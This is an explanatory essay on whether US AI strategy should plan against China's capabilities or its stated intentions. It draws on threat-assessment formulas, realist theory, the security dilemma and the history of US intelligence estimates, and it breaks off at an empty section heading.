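# Planning against a rival's capabilities rather than its stated intentions in AI strategy

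## What does it mean to plan against capabilities rather than intentions?

Planning against capabilities means preparing for what a rival is able to do rather than relying on what it says it wants. Soldiers and diplomats have mostly applied this old rule to armies and missiles, but its most contested use at present concerns artificial intelligence. China has strong AI firms, and its government talks mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. American officials must decide whether to prepare for the China of the official plans or for a China that sets out to build human-level AI before the United States does. Since the release of ChatGPT, American technologists and policymakers have described the two countries as running an escalating race. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, called that story powerful but misleading, arguing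 that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The debate was still going in June 2026, when guests on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discussed why the two countries had taken such different approaches.

If the rule is always sound, Washington should prepare for a Chinese race whether or not one is under way, so this dispute hardly matters. But if the rule holds only under certain conditions, the evidence about what Beijing wants matters a great deal.

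This kind of distrust is older than the AI dispute. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quoted Gary Locke, then the American ambassador in Beijing, as saying that people everywhere had a "question mark" about China's intentions. She also quoted Chinese officials who saw American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth".

### The terms

A capability is what a state could do with the forces, technology, money and people it has or could soon assemble. An important part of this is latent capability, which the state does not have yet but could build quickly from existing resources. A country that is not training a very large AI model, but has the chips, electricity and engineers to start next quarter, has a good deal of latent capability. An observer who looked only at its finished models would miss it.

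An intention is what a state's leaders aim or plan to do, including what they would do if circumstances changed. A stated intention is what leaders say the state aims to do, either directly or in plans and official texts. Lying is the most obvious reason the two might differ, but probably not the most common. Leaders may be undecided, or they may describe this year's policy truthfully and change it next year.

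A rival's leaders may also hold a conditional intention. Suppose a Chinese leader sincerely believes that human-level AI is far off and that the money does more good in factories, and he approves a plan on that basis. He would also order a crash programme to catch up if American laboratories came close to building it. That intention is real and involves no deceit, but it would probably not appear in any published document, and he may never have said it aloud. Americans partly control whether the condition is met, so their conduct could bring about the race they fear.

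AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. This is close to the common definition as The Wire China gives it, but definitions vary, so two officials who disagree about whether China wants AGI may only disagree about what the word means. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, so a country can improve its models every year and still fall further behind it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Because it is physical, it is probably the part of an AI capability that an outsider can most easily count.

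Racing means committing large-scale resources to reaching AGI before a rival. A fast follower is a country or firm that lets others reach the frontier, then quickly copies or matches them. Diffusion is the spread and use of AI through an economy, a state or foreign markets. A government could choose any of these as its main aim, and all of them need much the same compute and people. Some of the data centres that run office software for millions of users could also train a new model, and engineers who can match a foreign system within months are the people a racing government would want. A count of chips and engineers therefore does not show which aim a government has chosen, which is why the rule of planning against capabilities is relevant to AI.

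### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have a standard way of putting capability and intention together, and the research student Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Perceived threat is the product of a rival's perceived capability and perceived intent, so it falls to zero if either does. A hostile state with no means of attack is not seen as a threat, and neither is a heavily armed state with no wish to attack.

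Suppose we score two rivals from 0 to 1 on capability and hostile intent. The numbers are invented, and nobody has a way to measure either factor. Rival A is strong and seems content, while Rival B is weaker and openly hostile.

| Rival | Estimated capability | Estimated intent | Perceived threat | Perceived threat with intent fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.3 |

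By Singer's formula, B is more than two and a half times as great a threat as A. Following the maxim means setting intent to 1 for both, which reverses the ranking and gives A three times B's score. This matches the simplest definition of worst-case planning, which is choosing policy as if the rival held the most dangerous intention its capabilities allow.

The last column also shows the highest score each rival could reach with its present capabilities. B cannot pass 0.3, however hostile it becomes. A's score passes B's present 0.24 once its intent rises from 0.1 to about 0.27, which is not a large change when nobody can estimate intent to one decimal place. An analyst who relies on the first ranking assumes that she has not misjudged the intent of A's leaders by that much and that it will not rise by that much.

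Ignorance about intent does not by itself justify the 1, however. An analyst who knew nothing about either rival's intentions could just as well write 0.5 for both. She would get 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B, the same order that the maxim produces, but with scores half as high. So ignorance is a reason to rank rivals by capability, but treating the worst intention as certain takes a further argument. The level of the score matters as well as the order, because a finance ministry has to decide how much to spend.

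Singer's purpose was disarmament, and by Greenhough's account he concluded that states should hand their weapons over to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. She adds that the Cold War threat disappeared because hostile intent ended with the fall of the Soviet Union. That overstates the change, but the perceived threat did drop steeply while thousands of warheads remained. A planner who has fixed intent at 1 cannot register such a change. Nothing the rival's leaders say, sign or stop wanting lowers the score, so the only remedies left are to reduce the rival's capability or to outbuild it.

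The multiplication also has a weakness, because it treats capability and intent as independent. Saperstein (1994), in *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, observed that theorists had modelled arms growth separately from the warmth or hostility of relations, though common sense suggests that each affects the other. In the conditional intention described above, for example, one side's capability drives the other side's intent.

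Scholars disagree about how much intentions should count in judging a threat. Miguel (2013), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, describes classical realists as judging threat by differences in power alone, which amounts to planning against capabilities, while Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory adds geography, offensive weapons and perceived aggressiveness. Pomeroy, in *The Damocles Delusion*, finds that a sense of their own state's power leads people to perceive larger threats, because it makes them rely more on gut feeling and prior belief. Washington therefore has good reason to doubt its own high estimates of hostile intent, and it would be strange to respond by adopting the highest estimate possible.

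### Three claims inside the maxim

People who advise planning against a rival's capabilities rather than its intentions usually claim that nobody can know those intentions, that intentions can change faster than defences can be built, and that misjudging them is too dangerous. These claims depend on different evidence, and any one can be false while the others are true.

Outsiders do learn about a rival's intentions, from intercepted messages, defectors, budgets and past conduct, so the claim that intentions cannot be known is too strong. Defenders of the maxim can reasonably say that estimates of intent are less reliable than estimates of capability, but this may differ between technologies. A satellite can photograph a tank division but not a new method that halves the cost of training a model, and only a handful of people in one office may know of that method. Capability, like intent,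 has to be estimated, and Singer put the word "estimated" in front of both.

The claim about speed can be true even if today's intentions are perfectly well known. A leader can change policy in an afternoon, while data centres and power stations take years to build. But the leader's change of mind does no harm until his side has built something too. The claim therefore depends on whether warning time, the time between detecting a rival's move and that move taking effect, is longer than the time one's own response takes. Suppose the rival needs 36 months to turn a decision into a dangerous capability, its opponent notices after 6, and the opponent's response takes 24. Warning time is 30 months, and the opponent has six months to spare. If the rival needs only 18 months, warning time shrinks to 12 and the response arrives a year late. The more latent capability the rival has, the shorter the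 warning time. So the claim about speed is sometimes true and sometimes false, and one can at least try to find out which it is for any given technology.

The claim about cost depends on how much is at stake. Suppose preparing costs 1, being caught unprepared means a loss of 50, and preparation works. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of the hostile move is above 1 in 50, or 2 percent. If rival A's intent of 0.1 is read as a 10 percent chance, A is well above that threshold, so preparing is justified without treating the move as certain. If the loss is only 5, the threshold rises to 20 percent and preparing against A is a waste. Disputes about AGI often depend on the size of this loss, though nobody states it. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting and decisive advantage is assuming a loss far above 50. The calculation also omits the possibility that preparation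 may make the rival more hostile, which would be a harm beyond the money spent.

The dispute over China is easier to follow if we separate whether outsiders can know Beijing's intentions from how quickly those intentions could change. The Wire China's case concerns what Chinese strategy puts first now. It answers people who say that Beijing is already racing, and partly answers those who say that nobody can tell. Someone who replies that Beijing could change course next year has not refuted it, because that is a claim about speed. To support that claim, they need to estimate how long a Chinese crash programme would take and how soon Americans would notice.

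Planning against capabilities still requires a judgement about intent. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy many American cities, its leaders could in principle turn hostile, and the harm from misjudging them would be enormous. Yet American planners do not assume that Britain intends to attack. Planners use intentions, or something very like them, to decide who counts as a rival, and only then stop considering them.

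### Capabilities-based planning

That choice of rival separates the maxim from a Pentagon doctrine with a similar name. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001), a periodic statement of American defence strategy, announced a shift from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning. It was dated 30 September 2001, but officials had largely finished it before the attacks of September 11. Planners would concentrate on how an adversary might fight more than on who it might be or where the war might happen, because the United States could not know which states or groups would threaten it decades later but could anticipate the means they might use. In *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*, which appeared before the review, the military news service DVIDS quoted an official who went further and regarded other people's lists of likely enemies as immaterial.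 The Department of Defense still wanted better intelligence on what adversaries intended and planned, to help deter them.

The fullest account of the method came the next year from Paul K. Davis of RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon. His *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to provide capabilities suited to a wide range of challenges, within an economic framework. The capabilities in that definition are America's own, whereas those in the maxim are the rival's.

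Davis argued against a habit dating from Robert McNamara's years as defence secretary in the 1960s. Planners would pick one or two very demanding wars, specify the enemy, the warning time and the order of battle, and size the forces to win them, trusting that such forces could cope with anything else. He called this a trick, and thought it had worked reasonably well because the Soviet threat was so large and varied. After the Soviet collapse, planners substituted Iraq and North Korea, and in the 1990s they assumed both threats were larger than seemed likely. This suggests that wishful or convenient thinking can distort estimates of capability too.

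He also thought the popular contrast with "threat-based" planning was misleading, pointing out that nobody seriously proposed to spend nearly $400 billion a year as insurance against the abstract possibility of some threat somewhere. He objected to relying on a single enemy in a single scripted war, and the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise blamed single scenarios more than the use of threats. Critics were not persuaded. *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) argues that the Pentagon had stopped planning to fight an actual enemy and had found an intellectually lazy substitute for studying one. If that criticism is fair, it still doesn't apply to people who plan for a Chinese race to AGI, because they have one enemy in mind.

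So the 2001 review does not support assuming the worst about China, though the shared vocabulary makes that mistake easy. China appeared in two of the fifteen scenarios on Davis's illustrative list, once attacking Taiwan and once emerging as a regional competitor to the United States. A planner applying his method to AI would list China racing, China following fast, and China succeeding at diffusion as separate scenarios, then look for purchases within a limited budget that would help against several of them.

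## Why do realists refuse to rely on a rival's intentions?

A planner who follows Davis still has to judge which Chinese scenarios deserve the money, and that depends partly on what Beijing wants. Many realists, scholars who explain international politics mainly by power and each state's need to protect itself, doubt that anyone can safely judge a rival's intentions. The best-known version of this view is in John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* lists his assumptions: no government stands above the great powers, they all have some means of attack, they cannot be certain of one another's future intentions, they put survival first, and they act rationally. Mearsheimer argues that even contented governments with no hostile aims end up competing, because none can rule out an attack by the others.

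The rule of planning against capabilities needs two further premises, that defences take years to build and that misplaced trust can be fatal.

### Crowe's two Germanies

British officials were reasoning this way a century ago. In *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907) offered the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, two explanations of German conduct. Germany might be deliberately seeking mastery of Europe and the seas, or it might have no such plan and simply be promoting its trade and culture wherever it found a peaceful opening. Crowe saw a flaw in the first explanation, since a government with such a plan would have kept Britain friendly until it was ready to strike, and by his account Berlin had spent two decades picking quarrels. He could not choose between the explanations with much confidence, but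 he concluded that Britain did not have to. Unplanned expansion could turn into a plan at any stage, and German dominance would be just as dangerous if Germany had not intended it. The German fleet could not settle the question either, since under both explanations Germany would be wise to build the strongest navy it could afford.

His advice was milder than this reasoning might suggest. He thought Britain should not oppose German trade, peaceful expansion or shipbuilding, because trying to dictate the size of the German fleet would only make Germany more determined to build it. Britain should instead lay down two ships for every German one, stop making one-sided concessions, and resist as soon as Germany harmed British or allied interests.

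Crowe cared more about intentions than his conclusion implies, since he spent most of the memorandum reviewing German behaviour since the 1880s. He also observed that a state supreme at sea naturally frightens others, and he thought Britain could avert the danger by keeping its policy in harmony with the general interests of mankind. That works only if foreigners can recognise Britain's good intentions, so he expected others to trust Britain in a way he thought it imprudent to trust Germany. The Spectator (1928) singled out the memorandum when the British government published it after the First World War, along with comments by Lord Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, and Crowe's replies. Sanderson thought Crowe had been too hard on Germany, and suggested that the empire must look to a foreigner reading the British press like a sprawling giant that screams whenever anyone comes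 near.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Two firms can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses Rousseau's stag hunt to show what happens without a court. The hunters all prefer stag to rabbit, and they can trap a stag if everyone stays at their post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. So a hunter who wants the stag may still leave because he suspects that someone else will, and voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave. Governments also cannot bind their successors.

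But there has never been a world government, and relations between countries still range from close alliance to war, so something else must explain the difference. Part of the explanation is that governments deal with each other repeatedly. The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher game, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does. Jervis noted that even there, cooperation becomes possible once the players expect to keep playing, because a player who cheats loses the benefits of cooperation in later rounds.

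The prospect of future dealings does less to sustain an agreement on AGI if leaders believe the first country to reach it will gain a permanent advantage, because they would have no future cooperation to protect. Leaders who expect a long series of better models, with rivals trading the lead, have much more reason to think an agreement could last.

### Plans that outsiders cannot see

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato has taken the argument about uncertainty furthest. His *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives outsiders a reliable basis for judging its intentions. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. He holds that only a handful of people know these plans, even in open democracies, and that they want to keep them secret and can lie about them. An aggressor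 may pose as peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful government may pose as aggressive to deter attack, so even a hostile speech is not conclusive evidence. Rosato summarised the case for policymakers in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

Crowe's example of a reassuring statement came from 1904, when the German chancellor, Bülow, told parliament that the new understanding between Britain and France gave him no reason to fear for German interests in Morocco. About a year later, Germany threatened France with war over those interests.

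Rosato's critics mostly accept that statements of this sort prove little. Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and colleagues replied to him in the same journal in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had long argued that governments can learn from what a rival does. Kydd studies costly signals, which are gestures that a peaceful government would be willing to make and a hostile one would find too risky. Glaser has argued that a state can signal benign motives through arms control or by favouring defensive forces.

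An example with invented numbers shows how a costly signal works. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is hostile. A peaceful rival would have a 60 percent chance of admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres, and a hostile one a 10 percent chance. If the rival admits inspectors, Washington's estimate of the chance that it is hostile falls to about 14 percent. If the rival refuses, the estimate rises to about 69 percent. A speech promising peace would leave the estimate at 50 percent, because either kind of government would give one 90 percent of the time.

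Rosato replies that great powers rarely make such costly gestures, because deep arms cuts leave them vulnerable and may suggest weak resolve. In the example, this would mean that a peaceful rival admits inspectors only 15 percent of the time and a hostile one 5 percent. An inspection would still lower Washington's estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile to 25 percent, but inspections would happen in only one case in ten, and a refusal would raise the estimate only to about 53 percent. Kydd can therefore be right about what a costly signal shows, even if Rosato is right that governments seldom receive one.

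Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, examined the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms control. He concluded that governments can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. A strong advantage for the defence leads peaceful and hostile states alike to buy defensive weapons, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. Recipients also do not always interpret a signal as its sender hopes. *Price of Peace* (2020) reported two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and found that the Americans most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least. The subjects were members of the public, and trained analysts may do better, though officials have prior beliefs too.

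Governments may also learn more from each other's statements than Rosato allows. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, reviews research on how talk with no direct consequences for the speaker can change what governments believe about each other, even when adversaries talk in private. One mechanism is reputation, since a government caught bluffing will find it harder to make others believe its next threat. Reputation helps mostly with threats and disputes that will be resolved soon, and less with judging a ten-year technology plan, because nobody would discover a bluff in time.

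Critics also object that Rosato examines clues one at a time. If ten independent clues each multiply the odds of peaceful over hostile intentions by one and a half, together they multiply those odds by almost 58. *Against Optimism*, a chapter in Rosato's later book, rejects this argument, along with the claims that declarations, interests and actions can be reliable guides. His strongest ground is probably that clues about a government are seldom independent. Officials who want to look peaceful can coordinate speeches, budgets and summit meetings, so ten such clues are little better evidence than one. The remedy is to look for clues that no single office controls, such as hiring by private firms or quarrels between ministries.

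Rosato can also be too sweeping. He writes that the League of Nations and the United Nations have not required members to renounce force explicitly, but the UN Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force. His point that powerful states break such commitments and nobody can make them comply is much harder to dispute.

### Intentions that change

Rosato argues that even if an outsider learned exactly what Beijing plans today, the plan might not last. New leaders come to power, and shifts in power, new alliances and new technology give existing leaders reasons to change their minds. This is the hardest part of his case to answer, and it applies fairly strongly to AI, where a single technical result might persuade a sceptical government to spend heavily.

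Yet most of the causes on his list are public events. An observer can see a new leader, a new alliance or a widely reported technical result, and can reconsider then. Changes of mind that leave no trace are possible, but the argument works only if they are common. A more basic objection is that every country's future intentions are uncertain, including Britain's. American planners who do not arm against Britain therefore already regard some changes as too unlikely to matter.

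In his book, Rosato reports that mistrust persisted even in the friendliest cases, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States, and the United States and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. This is evidence against the claim that great powers come to trust one another completely, but it doesn't show that their estimates of intent had no effect. Britain and the United States avoided war, and Britain reduced its naval presence in American waters in the first years of the twentieth century, while American power was growing. A government that ignored intentions would have increased it.

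The claim that capability changes intention is more troubling. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), scholars dispute whether Chinese official texts show stable aims. One contributor points out that even if Beijing's goals are constant, its tolerance of risk has grown with its power. Its statements could then stay the same while its behaviour changed considerably. Someone who accepts this should watch Chinese capabilities closely, but using them as evidence of intent is different from planning on capabilities alone.

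### The price of a mistake

Military forces and power stations take years to build, so realists want to start before a rival's intentions are clear. How reasonable this is depends on how much a country could lose by waiting. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, when both faced the same uncertainty about intentions. Britain, an island with stable politics, could safely wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs.

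Americans argued over the same question when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Jervis quotes the advocates' view: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and they could have argued about that without knowing what Stalin wanted.

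People who fear coming second to AGI also need to explain what they would lose, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts the most extreme answer. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI would not give a country either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. Nobody could test such a system in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and equipment cut off from networks. Even a state with an enormous economic lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, coming second would be harmful but not fatal, at least militarily. Economic decline or subversion could still do great harm, and he takes mass subversion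 seriously.

In 1997, Stephen Brooks identified the main dispute among realists as whether governments respond to the mere possibility of attack or weigh its probability. A government that plans for the possibility will put military readiness ahead of long-term growth whenever the two conflict, because an attack is always possible. One that weighs the probability may accept some vulnerability now to become richer and stronger later. Mearsheimer's premise is that states can never be *certain* of a rival's good intentions. This is true, but it doesn't show whether an attack is likely, and few governments behave as if that uncertainty alone should decide their policy. Walt's balance-of-threat theory fits Western Europe after 1945, when governments there allied with the United States, the stronger superpower, against the Soviet Union, which was nearer and which they thought more hostile. If they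 had looked only at capabilities, they should have worried more about the United States.

Defenders of worst-case planning can instead point to the size of the loss, but that argument also depends on probability, so anyone who makes it has to estimate how likely the attack is and what the precautions cost.

### The security dilemma

One drawback of planning against capabilities is that the rival may react. Jervis described the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or trade. Grey argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the Germans knew that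 Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Officials who plan against capabilities easily miss the option of mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British memorandum of 1903 on building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia built alone, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The author concluded that Britain should build, but never listed the case in which neither side did. That would have left Britain as safe as if both had built, and saved the expense.

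According to Jervis, how severe the dilemma becomes depends mainly on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Suppose each side's forces can both attack and defend, and one dollar of its own forces offsets two dollars of its rival's. If one side adds $100 million, the other needs only $50 million to restore its position, the first replies with $25 million, and the total never passes $200 million. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the steps are 100, 150 and 225, and they keep growing. The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Together they give four cases:

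| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell the preparations apart** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but rivals can often both be safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma; attack is possible, but it gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought the most common situation in history had been one where defence had the advantage but offensive and defensive postures were hard to tell apart. Europe before 1914 came close to the case where postures are equally hard to tell apart but offence has the advantage, though largely because its leaders misjudged the technology. They expected quick victories, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

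Observers have great difficulty inferring a country's intentions from its AI preparations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so verifying a limit would mean inspecting a rival's military and economic secrets. A large data centre, like Crowe's German fleet, would make sense for a country with either intention. Jervis observed that governments find a rival's transport facilities more alarming if they have no commercial value. By that test, an outsider can infer almost nothing from a data centre full of paying customers, but rather more from one that its owner closes to customers. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by watermarks or distinct hardware. This might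 reduce fears about particular weapons, but it would do little to show whether a country was racing to AGI, because AGI would be a general-purpose system.

Whether offence has the advantage in AI depends on what counts as an attack. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expects AI to make cyber warfare and biological weapons much easier to pursue, which would favour attackers. For the AI race itself, the equivalent of Jervis's dollar test is whether matching a rival's advance costs less than making it. If a fast follower can copy cheaply, each side can let the other go ahead without panic. If the leader can use its best models to build better ones faster than anyone can copy them, a small lead grows and waiting becomes dangerous. Someone who expects a small lead to grow this way puts both countries in the top left-hand case, whatever either government intends.

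Realists also assume that outsiders can know a rival's capabilities. This is doubtful in AI, where a rival can advance through a better training method that satellites cannot photograph. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that the period before AGI is dangerous because governments will be unsure of their rivals' capabilities as well as their intentions. A planner who assumed the worst about both would give every large rival the maximum score in Singer's formula and could not rank them. She would have to go back to estimating probabilities, now for capabilities as well as intentions.

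## How do intelligence analysts estimate capabilities and intentions?

American intelligence agencies have been putting probabilities on rivals' capabilities and intentions since the start of the Cold War. They call the result an estimate, a formal judgement about something they cannot know for certain. The most authoritative kind, the National Intelligence Estimate, gives the joint view of all the agencies.

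### Who writes an estimate

An estimate usually begins with a question from the White House, a department or Congress. The National Intelligence Council, a small group of senior analysts who each cover a region or subject, breaks the question into narrower ones and finds someone to write a draft. Analysts from the agencies then argue over the draft line by line. An agency that still disagrees can record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. The heads of the agencies approve the final text. The process often takes months, but the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, took about three weeks.

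The procedure makes it hard for one agency to push a pet theory unopposed, but it also encourages wording that every agency can accept. It depends on analysts being able to contradict the president without losing their jobs. According to Just Security, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair and his deputy in 2025, days after the release of an assessment on Venezuela that did not support the administration's position. Her deputy chief of staff accused the officials of politicising intelligence. Gabbard also announced that the council would move from CIA headquarters to her own office. Judgements of intent are probably more exposed to this kind of pressure than missile counts, which analysts can check against photographs.

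### Putting numbers on words

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies estimated that there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The policy planning head was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

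He told this story in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964), an article for the CIA's in-house journal. He also described his remedy, which was to assign each phrase a range, so that "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought that numbers implied more precision than the evidence supported, and the agencies did not adopt his ranges as a common rule. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main publications.

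Today's analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website, these standards date from 2007, and the director approved revisions in 2015 and 2023. ODNI's *ICD 203* (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies) gives analysts seven bands:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
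| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

Kent wanted "probable" to mean at least 63 percent in Cold War estimates, but the directive sets the minimum at 55, so the word is slightly weaker in current estimates.

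The bands are precise enough for some decisions but too coarse for others. In the earlier example, preparing against a loss of 5 was worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of a hostile move. That is the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so the analysts' choice of term shows whether to prepare. For a loss of 50 the threshold was 2 percent, and "almost no chance" covers both sides of it. Officials who believe that losing a race to AGI would be catastrophic have this problem, because they need to know whether "almost no chance" means 1 percent or 4. The scale also has critics within the profession. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, called for a scale that policymakers would find useful and analysts could use.

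Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. The rating depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the soundness of the reasoning and how well the analysts understand the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Someone who draws from a sealed bag of red and blue balls may also say 50 percent for red, but with low confidence, because a few draws could change her estimate completely. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. An official who learns that analysts have low confidence in a judgement should expect it to change, and may want to pay for more intelligence before committing to an expensive policy.

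### Secrets and mysteries

Kent used an airfield to show how quickly an analyst can go beyond the evidence. Suppose an aerial photograph shows a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. That is close to a plain fact. The analyst adds that the airfield is almost certainly military, which she doesn't know, though its builders do. She then writes that the owners could lengthen the runway and use the field for long-range bombers, and probably will sooner or later. Perhaps nobody knows whether they will, since the owners may not have decided.

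In a 1994 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council in 1993 and 1994, gave two kinds of unknowns their usual names, secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody holds and a spy or a sensor could obtain, such as the number of a certain missile in the Soviet arsenal. A mystery has no answer yet. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later, which Yeltsin himself didn't know.

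Capabilities and intentions each involve both secrets and mysteries. The number of chips in a Chinese data centre is a secret about capability. The existence of a classified AGI programme, if there is one, is a secret that would be evidence of intention. Whether a new training method will work on a much larger scale is a mystery about capability, since even the engineers who designed it don't know. Whether Xi Jinping would order a crash programme after an American breakthrough in 2028 is a mystery about intention, and Xi himself may not know.

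Rosato's argument that a handful of officials hide their plans is about secrets. Better spying would weaken that argument, but it would help much less with decisions that those officials have not yet made. For these, analysts can study what the leaders value, who advises them and how they behaved in similar situations, and then estimate what they would probably do under stated conditions. Intelligence agencies have long written such estimates, and during the Vietnam War they repeatedly estimated how Hanoi, Beijing and Moscow would react to particular American moves. Analysts could estimate in much the same way how Beijing would react if an American laboratory announced AGI.

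### Soviet missiles and Soviet purposes

American intelligence agencies had to estimate both Soviet capabilities and Soviet intentions from the start. The third National Intelligence Estimate, of November 1950, was titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*. For about a decade, the agencies had little firm evidence on either. American reconnaissance satellites returned their first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. From then on, analysts could find missile sites while the Soviets were still digging them, and counts of existing launchers became fairly reliable.

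Officials planning American forces needed projections years ahead, but analysts could not count missiles that the Soviets had not begun to build. Soviet factories could have supported many different totals, so forecasting one meant assuming something about what Moscow wanted. Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, reviewed the record in a 2003 CIA volume on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union. Analysts were much better at describing existing forces than at predicting future ones, and they erred in both directions. In the 1950s they forecast far more bombers and missiles than the Soviets built, the error behind the "missile gap". In the mid-1960s they doubted that Moscow would try to match the American force of intercontinental missiles, and their projections for the end of the decade were too low. The Soviet Union overtook the United States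 in launchers around 1970. A good part of each error came from misjudging what Moscow intended to build rather than what it could build.

In 1969 American intelligence agencies had plenty of evidence about a Soviet weapon but disagreed over what it was for. The Soviets were testing their largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, told Congress that the Soviets were seeking a first-strike capability, meaning the power to destroy American missiles before the United States could launch them. The disagreement was partly technical, because CIA analysts doubted that the Soviets could aim the three warheads at separate targets, which an efficient attack on American silos would require.

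The rest was about intent. The draft estimate included a paragraph judging it highly unlikely that the Soviets would try to build a first-strike capability during the period it covered. The drafters reasoned that Moscow would consider the cost too high, would think it impossible to counter all the American forces at once, and would expect the United States to detect the effort and match it. Richard Helms, the CIA director, removed the paragraph after Laird's office objected that it contradicted the secretary's public position. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored it as a footnote. A Senate committee under Frank Church described the episode in 1976.

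The drafters could argue about Soviet purposes without knowing what Soviet leaders were thinking, because they asked what a reasonable Soviet official would think he could achieve. This method can fail because officials sometimes take risks that outside analysts consider unreasonable, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when he put missiles in Cuba, contrary to the agencies' expectations. The method is harder to apply to AGI, since American experts disagree about whether AGI is feasible soon, and analysts would first have to find out what Chinese officials believe about it.

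### Inferring intentions from weapons

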